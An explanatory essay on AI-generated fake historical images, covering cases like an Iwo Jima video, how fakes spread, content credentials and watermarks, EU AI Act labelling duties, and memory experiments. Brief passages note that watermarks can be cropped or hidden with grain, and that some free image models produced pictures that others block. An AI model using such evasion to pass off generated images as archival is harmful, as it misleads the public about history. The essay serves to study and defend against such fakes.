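DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes a YouTube video made with Veo, Google's video model, and based on Joe Rosenthal's photograph of the flag-raising on Iwo Jima. The camera moves in on the soldiers with the flag and shows their faces as they look into the distance. The account promises "patriotic stories" that are educational and entertaining. Only a watermark in the bottom right corner identifies the video as AI.

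DW also wrongly states that no authentic film of the moment exists. Marine Sergeant William Genaust filmed the flag-raising in colour and died in the fighting nine days later, according to the National Archives' *Anniversary of the Battle for Iwo Jima*, which includes a clip. The mistake makes the Veo video seem to fill a gap in the archive that does not exist. In the DW article, media researcher Roland Meyer warned that AI can appear to fill "supposed or actual" gaps in the historical record.

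The generated video's invented faces do more harm than its invented movement. For decades, people were unsure which men were in Rosenthal's photograph, but the video hides that doubt by giving each man a clear face. The National Archives Foundation's *The Winding Journey of Bill Genaust’s Flag Raising Footage* (2017) mentions an investigation by the archive into the men's identities.

Another video in the DW article was posted as surveillance footage of the Chernobyl disaster. It has no watermark, but its on-screen text misspells "moment", and X users added a note identifying it as AI-generated. Such notes help people who see the original post, but they are lost when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

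### Invented Black history

Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, complains about accounts that promise a lost story about slavery or Reconstruction and then make one up. The complaint is plausible, but Greene does not identify any stories or accounts, so the article does not establish a particular case.

Nancy Green, who was born into slavery, became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes and one of the first African-American models. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) reports that a Facebook "history" page showed her as a white woman. The picture removes what made her career historically important, and viewers who had never heard of Green would have had no reason to doubt it.

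For the same AAP article, journalists tested several popular free image models in April 2025. Within seconds, the models produced realistic pictures of Adolf Hitler and Winston Churchill in a warm embrace, and of Volodymyr Zelensky sharing a joke with Vladimir Putin. Wise doesn't name the models or report how many attempts failed, so the test doesn't show how reliably they produce such pictures. The embrace is easy to refute because Hitler and Churchill never met, but an invented street scene from 1940 would be much harder to disprove.

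Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research group on digital Holocaust memory, told Wise that many models block words such as "Hitler". At least one of the free models evidently did not block the request. Richardson-Walden also warned that "we risk making the Holocaust invisible" if AI becomes a main source of information and refuses only this subject.

### How a fake enters the record

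A picture usually loses its original caption when people repost it. Someone who saves an image doesn't save the forum, comments or fact-check around it, and they write a new caption, or none, when they post it again. A search engine can then show the copy to people who never visit the page it came from. If ten sites carry the picture, a careful user looking for confirmation will find ten seemingly independent sources that all go back to one.

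Generated material is easier to pass off as archive material when it is mixed with genuine footage. Wise describes a US Secret Service advertisement, posted by Donald Trump, that combined AI-generated video of Abraham Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt with real footage of John F. Kennedy and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Lincoln died three decades before cinema, so most viewers will realise that his scenes are artificial. But real film of Roosevelt exists, and a few seconds of the generated video of him could pass for it if cut from the advertisement.

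From there, a picture editor could put the fake in a book or documentary, or someone could donate it to a local archive as part of a family's digital collection. It could also end up in training data. A filter like LAION-5B's would probably let it through, because an image of two men with a biplane matches a caption about the Wright brothers. A model trained on enough copies would generate images of the brothers with blond hair.

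### Anachronisms that nobody notices

Some of these errors are visible only to people who know the period. Baron (2025) builds a broader argument on this point in *The Anachronism Machine*, writing that an anachronism "may or may not happen, depending on the knowledge of the viewer". One of her examples is a picture of Abraham Lincoln holding a boom box, a portable stereo from the late 20th century. People who know when boom boxes appeared will find it funny, while others will see a seamless photograph that gives no sign of the error.

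This matters to Baron because the things people could not do are part of what defines a period. If viewers lose sight of those limits, they will assume that life has always been roughly as it is now, and find it harder to imagine that it could change. The philosopher Jacques Rancière takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the idea of anachronism treats a period as a single whole that everyone in it must resemble, which leaves out people who did not fit their time. Baron agrees that many ways of living coexist in any period, but replies that some things were still impossible for everyone. Lincoln, for example, could not have recorded his speeches on tape.

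She also argues that when a filmmaker reuses an old newsreel, viewers can sense that somebody else made it, at another time and for another purpose. But an image model blends propaganda, home movies and superhero films, so viewers cannot trace any part of the result to a maker or a date.

Baron's experiments support this second point better than the first. She asked ChatGPT for a still from archival footage and got a crowd in a vaguely European city, with headgear from different places and the film's sprocket holes along the wrong edges. A "then and now" pair of street scenes also looked wrong to her. As she says, these pictures have no identifiable time or place, but they didn't fool her, and she did not show them to anyone with less knowledge. She also thinks someone probably made the Lincoln picture in Photoshop; AI lets people make such pictures faster and in greater numbers.

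The fakes in this section give her some support. Few people know that Ford's first car had a tiller, so most people who saw the fake probably didn't notice the steering wheel. She fears that AI could annihilate our sense of history, but the documented contamination is limited to a few prominent search results and many social media posts. None of these cases involves a fake in an archive's catalogue, a history book or a known training set, and nobody seems to have measured what share of search results for historical events is AI-generated. Contamination of undisclosed training data would be especially hard to detect.

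### Labels, credentials and watermarks

A visible label is the simplest remedy but also the easiest to remove. Someone can crop out a corner watermark in seconds, and DW reports that people often remove watermarks. Labels that a platform displays beside a picture are lost when someone copies the picture elsewhere. Platforms also fail to label many pictures, as Meta did in Possin's sample of Holocaust posts.

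C2PA metadata, also called content credentials, is harder to forge. The software that makes or edits a picture records what it did, adds a fingerprint calculated from the file, and signs the record cryptographically. If someone later changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a screenshot of the picture looks the same and has no record. Many websites also discard metadata when they compress uploaded pictures.

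A missing credential is very weak evidence that a historical picture is fake. Nobody signed photographs cryptographically in 1903, so real and generated pictures of the Wright brothers can both lack credentials. An archive can sign its scans, as Dachau and Flossenbürg have tried, but the signature confirms only that the archive made the scan and that nobody has altered it since. If someone printed a generated picture on old paper and an archive accepted the print as genuine, the archive's signed scan would also carry a valid credential.

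An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves, so it can survive a screenshot. But a detector normally recognises only the patterns it was designed for, and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Heavy editing can also damage the pattern, and adding film grain, blur and scratches to make a picture look older might help to hide its origin.

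Watermarks can also lead people to mistake genuine photographs for generated ones. If someone sharpens a photograph from 1945 with an AI tool that marks everything it produces, a detector may flag the result as AI-generated. A careful user would still need to find out what the tool had done.

### What European law now requires

Two of the duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act apply to generated pictures. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use such systems professionally must visibly label deep fakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how to interpret both duties.

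The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

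Enforcement is only beginning. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland opened the first national enforcement office on 28 October, and that common technical standards for marking and detection are still being prepared. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June that companies can follow for now. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires several layers of marking. Using several layers makes sense because a watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata.

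Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), deep fakes include realistic scenes that evoke historical events and depictions of people who never existed but plausibly could have, even if the maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. A generated cartoon of a historical photograph doesn't count, because nobody would mistake it for a historical record.

The Act doesn't require labels on the Tank Man selfie, the Wright brothers picture, the Iwo Jima video or the picture of Nancy Green. The guidelines exempt deep fakes made before 2 August 2026, and DW published its article about the Iwo Jima video on 19 July. The European Commission still encourages people to label older deep fakes.

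If the same four fakes were made today, the owners of the Facebook pages and the YouTube channel would have to label theirs if they regularly earned money from them. This applies even to owners outside the EU who post on the open internet, though a regulator would have to identify them before it could enforce the rule. A small label in the corner would probably not be enough, because information that viewers can easily overlook doesn't count as clear.

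The Tank Man selfie would still need no visible label, because the guidelines exempt private individuals, even when they spread deep fakes on social media. A draft from May would have required labels on private posts that could influence political opinion, according to heise online's *AI Transparency*, but the final guidelines don't include that requirement. The selfie might not count as a deep fake anyway, since visitors to a Midjourney forum expect generated pictures. It reached Google because strangers spread it beyond the forum, but people who post a picture only have to consider its foreseeable audience.

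Google would have no duty to label the picture under Article 50 either. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms and others who only pass on content to preserve marks and labels, but the Act doesn't make them responsible for labelling. Midjourney would have to mark the file, though. If the mark survived and Google checked for it, Google could keep the picture out of its most prominent results. This may be the law's most useful effect on historical fakes, but Article 50 doesn't require Google to check. The Digital Services Act does require the largest search engines to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission presents machine-readable marks as a way to help with that.

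Article 50 also doesn't explicitly cover the underlying models, only the systems built on them. The European Commission encourages model developers to add marks too, but someone who builds a private tool from a downloaded model may still get unmarked pictures.

The guidelines list converting a picture from black and white to colour, or the reverse, among minor edits that need no mark. This exemption is odd from a historian's point of view, because an AI tool that colours a photograph has to guess the colour of a uniform or a flag, and a wrong guess is a factual error. Without a mark, a viewer may not realise that the colours are guesses. Requiring a mark would also have a drawback, because a detector might then flag thousands of genuine photographs.

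### What archives and museums can do

Museums can avoid much of the confusion by presenting generated pictures as reconstructions. DW gives the example of Pompeii, where archaeologists used AI to show what a victim of the AD 79 eruption might have looked like. They based the picture on their findings and described it as a scientific reconstruction. But a caption on a museum's website gets lost as easily as one on Reddit, so it would be safer to write "reconstruction" across the picture.

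Archives have the different problem of establishing where their material comes from. Baron thinks digital copies should never have the same authority as photographs and other physical records. She points out that some archives and libraries threw away old newspapers after digitising them. Keeping the originals lets later researchers examine details such as the age of the paper or the emulsion on a negative. This doesn't help with photographs that were digital from the start, and the originals of even famous records are sometimes missing.

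During its investigation of the flag-raisers, the National Archives discovered that it had never received the film Genaust shot on Iwo Jima, according to the National Archives Foundation. A specialist had to piece together how the film was developed, assembled and used during the war. A close match with Rosenthal's photograph would not have been enough to authenticate the footage, because a video made from the photograph could also match it closely.

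## What false pictures of public events do to memory

In *Changing History* (2007), Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed Italians genuine or altered photographs of two protests, then asked what they remembered of the events. The protests were the one in Beijing in 1989, shown in the Tank Man photograph, and a 2003 march in Rome against the war in Iraq. The study was done long before an AI-generated selfie of Tank Man was posted on Reddit, and nobody seems to have repeated it with generated pictures of historical events. It is therefore still the closest test of what happens when a picture changes an event's emotional theme.

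### Riot police at a peace march

Sacchi and colleagues added a crowd on both sides of the line of tanks in the Beijing photograph, which mainly changed the apparent scale of the event. The original Rome photograph showed peaceful marchers in front of the Colosseum, and the researchers made the protest look like a confrontation by adding police officers and aggressive-looking demonstrators. According to iMediaEthics' *Memories altered by Photoshopped images*, they also removed a peace sign, and some of the added figures had obscured faces.

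A teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, describes a first experiment with 187 students, 156 of them women. Each student saw one picture of each of two events in a printed questionnaire. Some saw two genuine pictures, some saw two doctored ones, and some saw one of each. Each picture then appeared again with a caption naming the event and its date. On the next page, the students answered questions from memory.

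Students who saw the image with the added crowd gave higher estimates of how many people took part in the Beijing protest, but they did not rate the protest as more violent. A crowd is not violent in itself, and many of the students probably already thought of Tiananmen as violent.

Students who saw the doctored Rome picture rated the march as more violent and more negative than those who saw the genuine photograph. They were also more likely to report fighting, damage and injuries. Of this group, 67% said people had been injured, compared with 34% of those who saw the genuine photograph, a gap of 33 points with a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

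Every group saw a picture, so part of the gap may come from the genuine photograph, whose calm marchers could have lowered people's estimates. The doctored picture also made the event seem less familiar. Of those who saw it, 51.6% said they knew the event well, compared with 73.6% of the others. Perhaps some students did not connect the picture with the march they knew about, and so relied on the picture more.

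A second experiment, with 112 people aged 50 to 84, had similar results. Only this older group was asked, on a questionnaire, how likely they were to join a similar demonstration. Those who had seen the doctored Rome picture said they were less willing, but nobody checked whether they later attended one.

### Fakes that people know are fake

*Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (Nash, 2018) used the same method to test whether a doctored picture affects only people who think it is real. In the first of three experiments, 203 British adults saw a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. One group saw the genuine picture, and another saw a version with riot police, protest placards and a worried runner. A third group saw that version with a note that it had been Photoshopped. The other two experiments, with 174 and 217 people,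 used a photograph of the 2011 royal wedding with protesters added, either convincingly or so badly that a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

In all three experiments, people who had seen a doctored picture thought more of the spectators had been protesters. Nash describes this effect as medium-sized, and the effect on the estimated number of arrests as somewhat smaller. Most other answers barely changed. Of the 28 comparisons in the three experiments, 8 were statistically significant, while Sacchi and colleagues found significant effects in 16 of 27. The pictures had no reliable effect on whether people would attend or protest at a similar event. This weakens the finding about future protest, although joining a peace march is a different decision from going to see a royal wedding.

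The note and the bad editing did not reliably reduce the effect. Obvious fakes seemed to influence the estimates of protesters slightly less than convincing ones, but the difference fell just short of significance, so a modest benefit is still possible. Most people probably read the note, since 27 of 32 volunteers in a separate check could repeat roughly what it said. Nash suggests that seeing protesters and police may make unrest feel familiar or call up images of other protests, even when the viewer knows the picture is fake.

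### Edited pictures and short videos

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI-edited pictures affected 200 Americans' memory of the originals. The participants looked through 24 pictures in two minutes, played Pac-Man for another two minutes, and then saw a second set. The researchers had prepared AI-edited versions of half of the pictures, for example adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether a bride had been smiling.

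Each of the four groups had 50 people and saw a different second set. These are the results for the 12 pictures that had an edited version:

| Second set | False memories | Average number out of 12 | Confidence in them (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures again | 18.9% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 23.7% | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 38.7% | 4.6 | 5.4 |

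A false memory here means a wrong answer, and even people who saw the originals twice gave some. Editing added about 1.5 wrong answers out of 12 to that baseline, and editing combined with video added about 2.4. People in the group with both editing and video were also 19% more confident in their wrong answers than those who saw only originals.

Few of the 12 pictures were historical. Four came from the documentary and archive category, which also included nature and other cultures. The number of false memories rose similarly for these four.

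The test also measured memory of a picture rather than memory of an event. Participants saw two nearly identical pictures a few minutes apart and had to say which details belonged to the first. Confusing two such pictures is easier than misremembering a protest.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues put the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set for everyone in the study, including the group that saw only originals. They stress that false memories increased despite the label, but without an unlabelled group, they can't tell whether the label reduced the effect.

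*Seeing is Deceiving?* (Scholz and Weidmann, 2025) reports a more recent experiment similar to the Beijing test. The researchers used a generative model to enlarge or shrink the crowds in social media pictures of protests, and people's estimates of crowd size rose or fell accordingly. However, the participants were judging the pictures, so the results show that the edits were convincing, not that they changed memory.

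### Pictures compared with words

None of these experiments compared the false picture with a false sentence. The Italian students might have reported just as many injuries after reading that police had clashed with marchers in Rome.

Experiments suggest that written descriptions can be as effective at creating false memories as deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of real people doing or saying things they never did. Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* describes a study of invented film remakes with different actors, in which text descriptions produced false memories about as often as the videos did.

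In Soto-Sanfiel and Fu's *Deepfaking the Past* (2026), 332 Americans either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie telling a story in the first person or read the same story as text. The readers remembered more and found the account more truthful, both immediately and a week later. In a related study of 813 people, *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, readers also became more absorbed in the scientists' life stories than viewers did. These results count against the idea that realistic video is uniquely persuasive. However, most people will realise that a talking Marie Curie is artificial, and they may not realise this about a fake sepia photograph of two men and a biplane.

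### Can viewers tell?

People are not much better than chance at recognising generated pictures. More than 12,500 players of an online quiz gave about 287,000 answers and were right 62% of the time (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*). In another study, 165 people averaged 54% on pictures chosen to be difficult (Pavão, 2025, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*).

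How often people recognise a picture as AI-generated depends heavily on the model that made it. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 people pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants recognised 63.7% of the generated pictures overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. In TempViz, that model also did well on image quality but often got the date wrong.

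The subject of a generated picture also affects how often people recognise it as generated. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58.3% of generated pictures of everyday life but only 39.6% of those on subjects such as war, disasters and politics, and mistook most of the latter for real ones. They correctly accepted about 80% of the genuine pictures in both groups.

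A picture's emotional content doesn't seem to make it more convincing. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese showed 292 people in Britain pictures used as disinformation. People were more likely to accept generated pictures that looked realistic, but emotional content made no significant difference. Whether a picture seems to prove a claim may matter more. In an experiment reported in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), people believed false headlines more when the picture was realistic and seemed to be strong evidence for the claim.

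None of these studies tested whether people can tell generated historical images from archive photographs. Grain, blur and the lack of colour can hide a model's mistakes, which could make the task harder, but people who know the period could find it easier because they can check details such as the tiller on Henry Ford's car. In October 2024, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported that Marina Amaral and another specialist believed they could still recognise fake historical pictures by eye, but this was their own opinion.

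The closest study on historical material is *Analisis foto hasil manipulasi artificial intelligence (AI) berdasarkan literasi sejarah*, a qualitative Indonesian paper on how secondary-school students judged AI-manipulated historical photographs. Some students looked for visual clues, while others talked to friends or searched for other sources. Knowledge of history was the strongest part of their analysis. Because the study is qualitative, it can't be used to estimate how often students in general would be fooled.

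Training makes people somewhat better at telling fake images from real ones. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short lessons improved recognition of deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of 32 intelligence analysts rose by 9 points after 30 minutes of training. Most of the improvement was on genuine pictures, which the analysts had too often called fake.

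### What labels change

Labels make people less likely to believe a picture. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six posts had genuine photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. For two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The participants rated whether each event had happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

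Either label lowered the rating by about 0.09, roughly a quarter of the typical spread in people's ratings. A picture rated 0.50 without a label would be rated about 0.41 with one, so apparently many people still thought the event might have happened. The label's wording made no detectable difference.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that people who had seen labels rated unlabelled pictures slightly higher, by 0.019, presumably because they took the missing label as a sign that a picture was real. The increase was significant for genuine photographs, but for unlabelled AI pictures it was smaller and could have been due to chance. A larger study might still find an effect on ratings of AI pictures, which would matter because so many historical fakes carry no label.

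This result seems to conflict with Nash's because the researchers asked different questions. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event in the picture had happened, while Nash asked about an event that everyone knew had happened. Someone can accept that a picture of the torch relay is fake and still come away overestimating the number of protesters.

### Doubt about genuine photographs

The Auschwitz Memorial worries that fakes will make people doubt real photographs, and many people already doubt news pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched picture from DALL·E. Of those shown the genuine photograph, 47.2% said afterwards that it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those shown the unlabelled DALL·E picture.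 Crediting the photographer and agency reduced the figure for the genuine photograph only to 42.9%.

These people may not all have been suspicious when they read the article. The question allowed only yes or no, so anyone unsure had to guess, and guessing would produce answers close to 50%. The test also used only one genuine photograph. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people wrongly rejected only about 20% of genuine pictures.

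Neither the generated picture nor the labels significantly changed how many people signed up for the outlet's newsletter. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was genuine. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief made people less likely to sign up, but they did not assign beliefs at random. People who already distrusted the outlet might both suspect its picture and refuse its newsletter.

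The study shows that many people will call a real photograph fake, but it does not show that seeing fakes made them do so. Researchers could test for that effect, which none of these experiments did, by showing one group a series of generated historical pictures and another group only genuine ones, then asking both about the same archive photographs.

### From a questionnaire to public memory

In the experiments by Sacchi, Nash and Pataranutaporn, people answered within minutes of seeing the last picture. The effect could have faded by the next day, or it could have grown, because people sometimes remember a claim after forgetting that its source was unreliable. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu waited a week and found that belief in the deepfakes fell faster than belief in the text, but they did not design their videos to change what people thought about a particular event.

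The participants also had no competing sources. The Italian students read in a university questionnaire that the picture showed the Rome march, and they could not look up a news report or another photograph. Outside the laboratory, someone who sees a false picture of a famous event will probably see genuine ones too. But few people will see another photograph of an obscure Holocaust victim. A fake that circulates widely may also reach the same person many times, and Nash cites research in which repetition made claims seem truer, even when people knew the source was unreliable.

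In Medical Xpress (2007), Loftus presented the Italian results as proof that anyone can tamper with people's recollections. But the students may have formed false beliefs rather than false memories. A student who sees riot police in a picture of the Rome march can reasonably infer from this false evidence that somebody got hurt. Most of the students were also children in 1989, so they would have had few memories of the Beijing protest to distort.

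Someone who lived through an event can also mistake a false picture of it for their own memory. *Face/Off*, the paper on the invented film remakes, explains this with source monitoring, the theory that remembering includes working out where a mental image came from. A person who was at the Rome march could later see the doctored picture, forget where the image of the police came from, and believe they had witnessed it. A person born in 2010 is too young to make that mistake about the march, but can still come to believe from the picture that it was violent.

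The best evidence for false memories of public events comes from a 2013 study by Frenda and colleagues, which Nash describes. They showed people doctored photographs of political events that never happened, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. Nearly half said they remembered the events, especially events that suited their politics, though some may only have been guessing. First-hand memory can protect people from false pictures. Peter Kraus, for example, noticed that the boy in a supposed photograph of his childhood had no glasses.

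Almost nobody alive today can check a picture of the Wright brothers or the Western Front in this way. For younger people, a generated picture may be the first they see of an event. Sacchi and colleagues' experiments leave open what effect a false picture has on someone who is new to an event, because they used events that most participants already knew. If knowledge of history helps people judge such pictures, as the Indonesian study suggests, people who are only just learning about an event may be the easiest to mislead.
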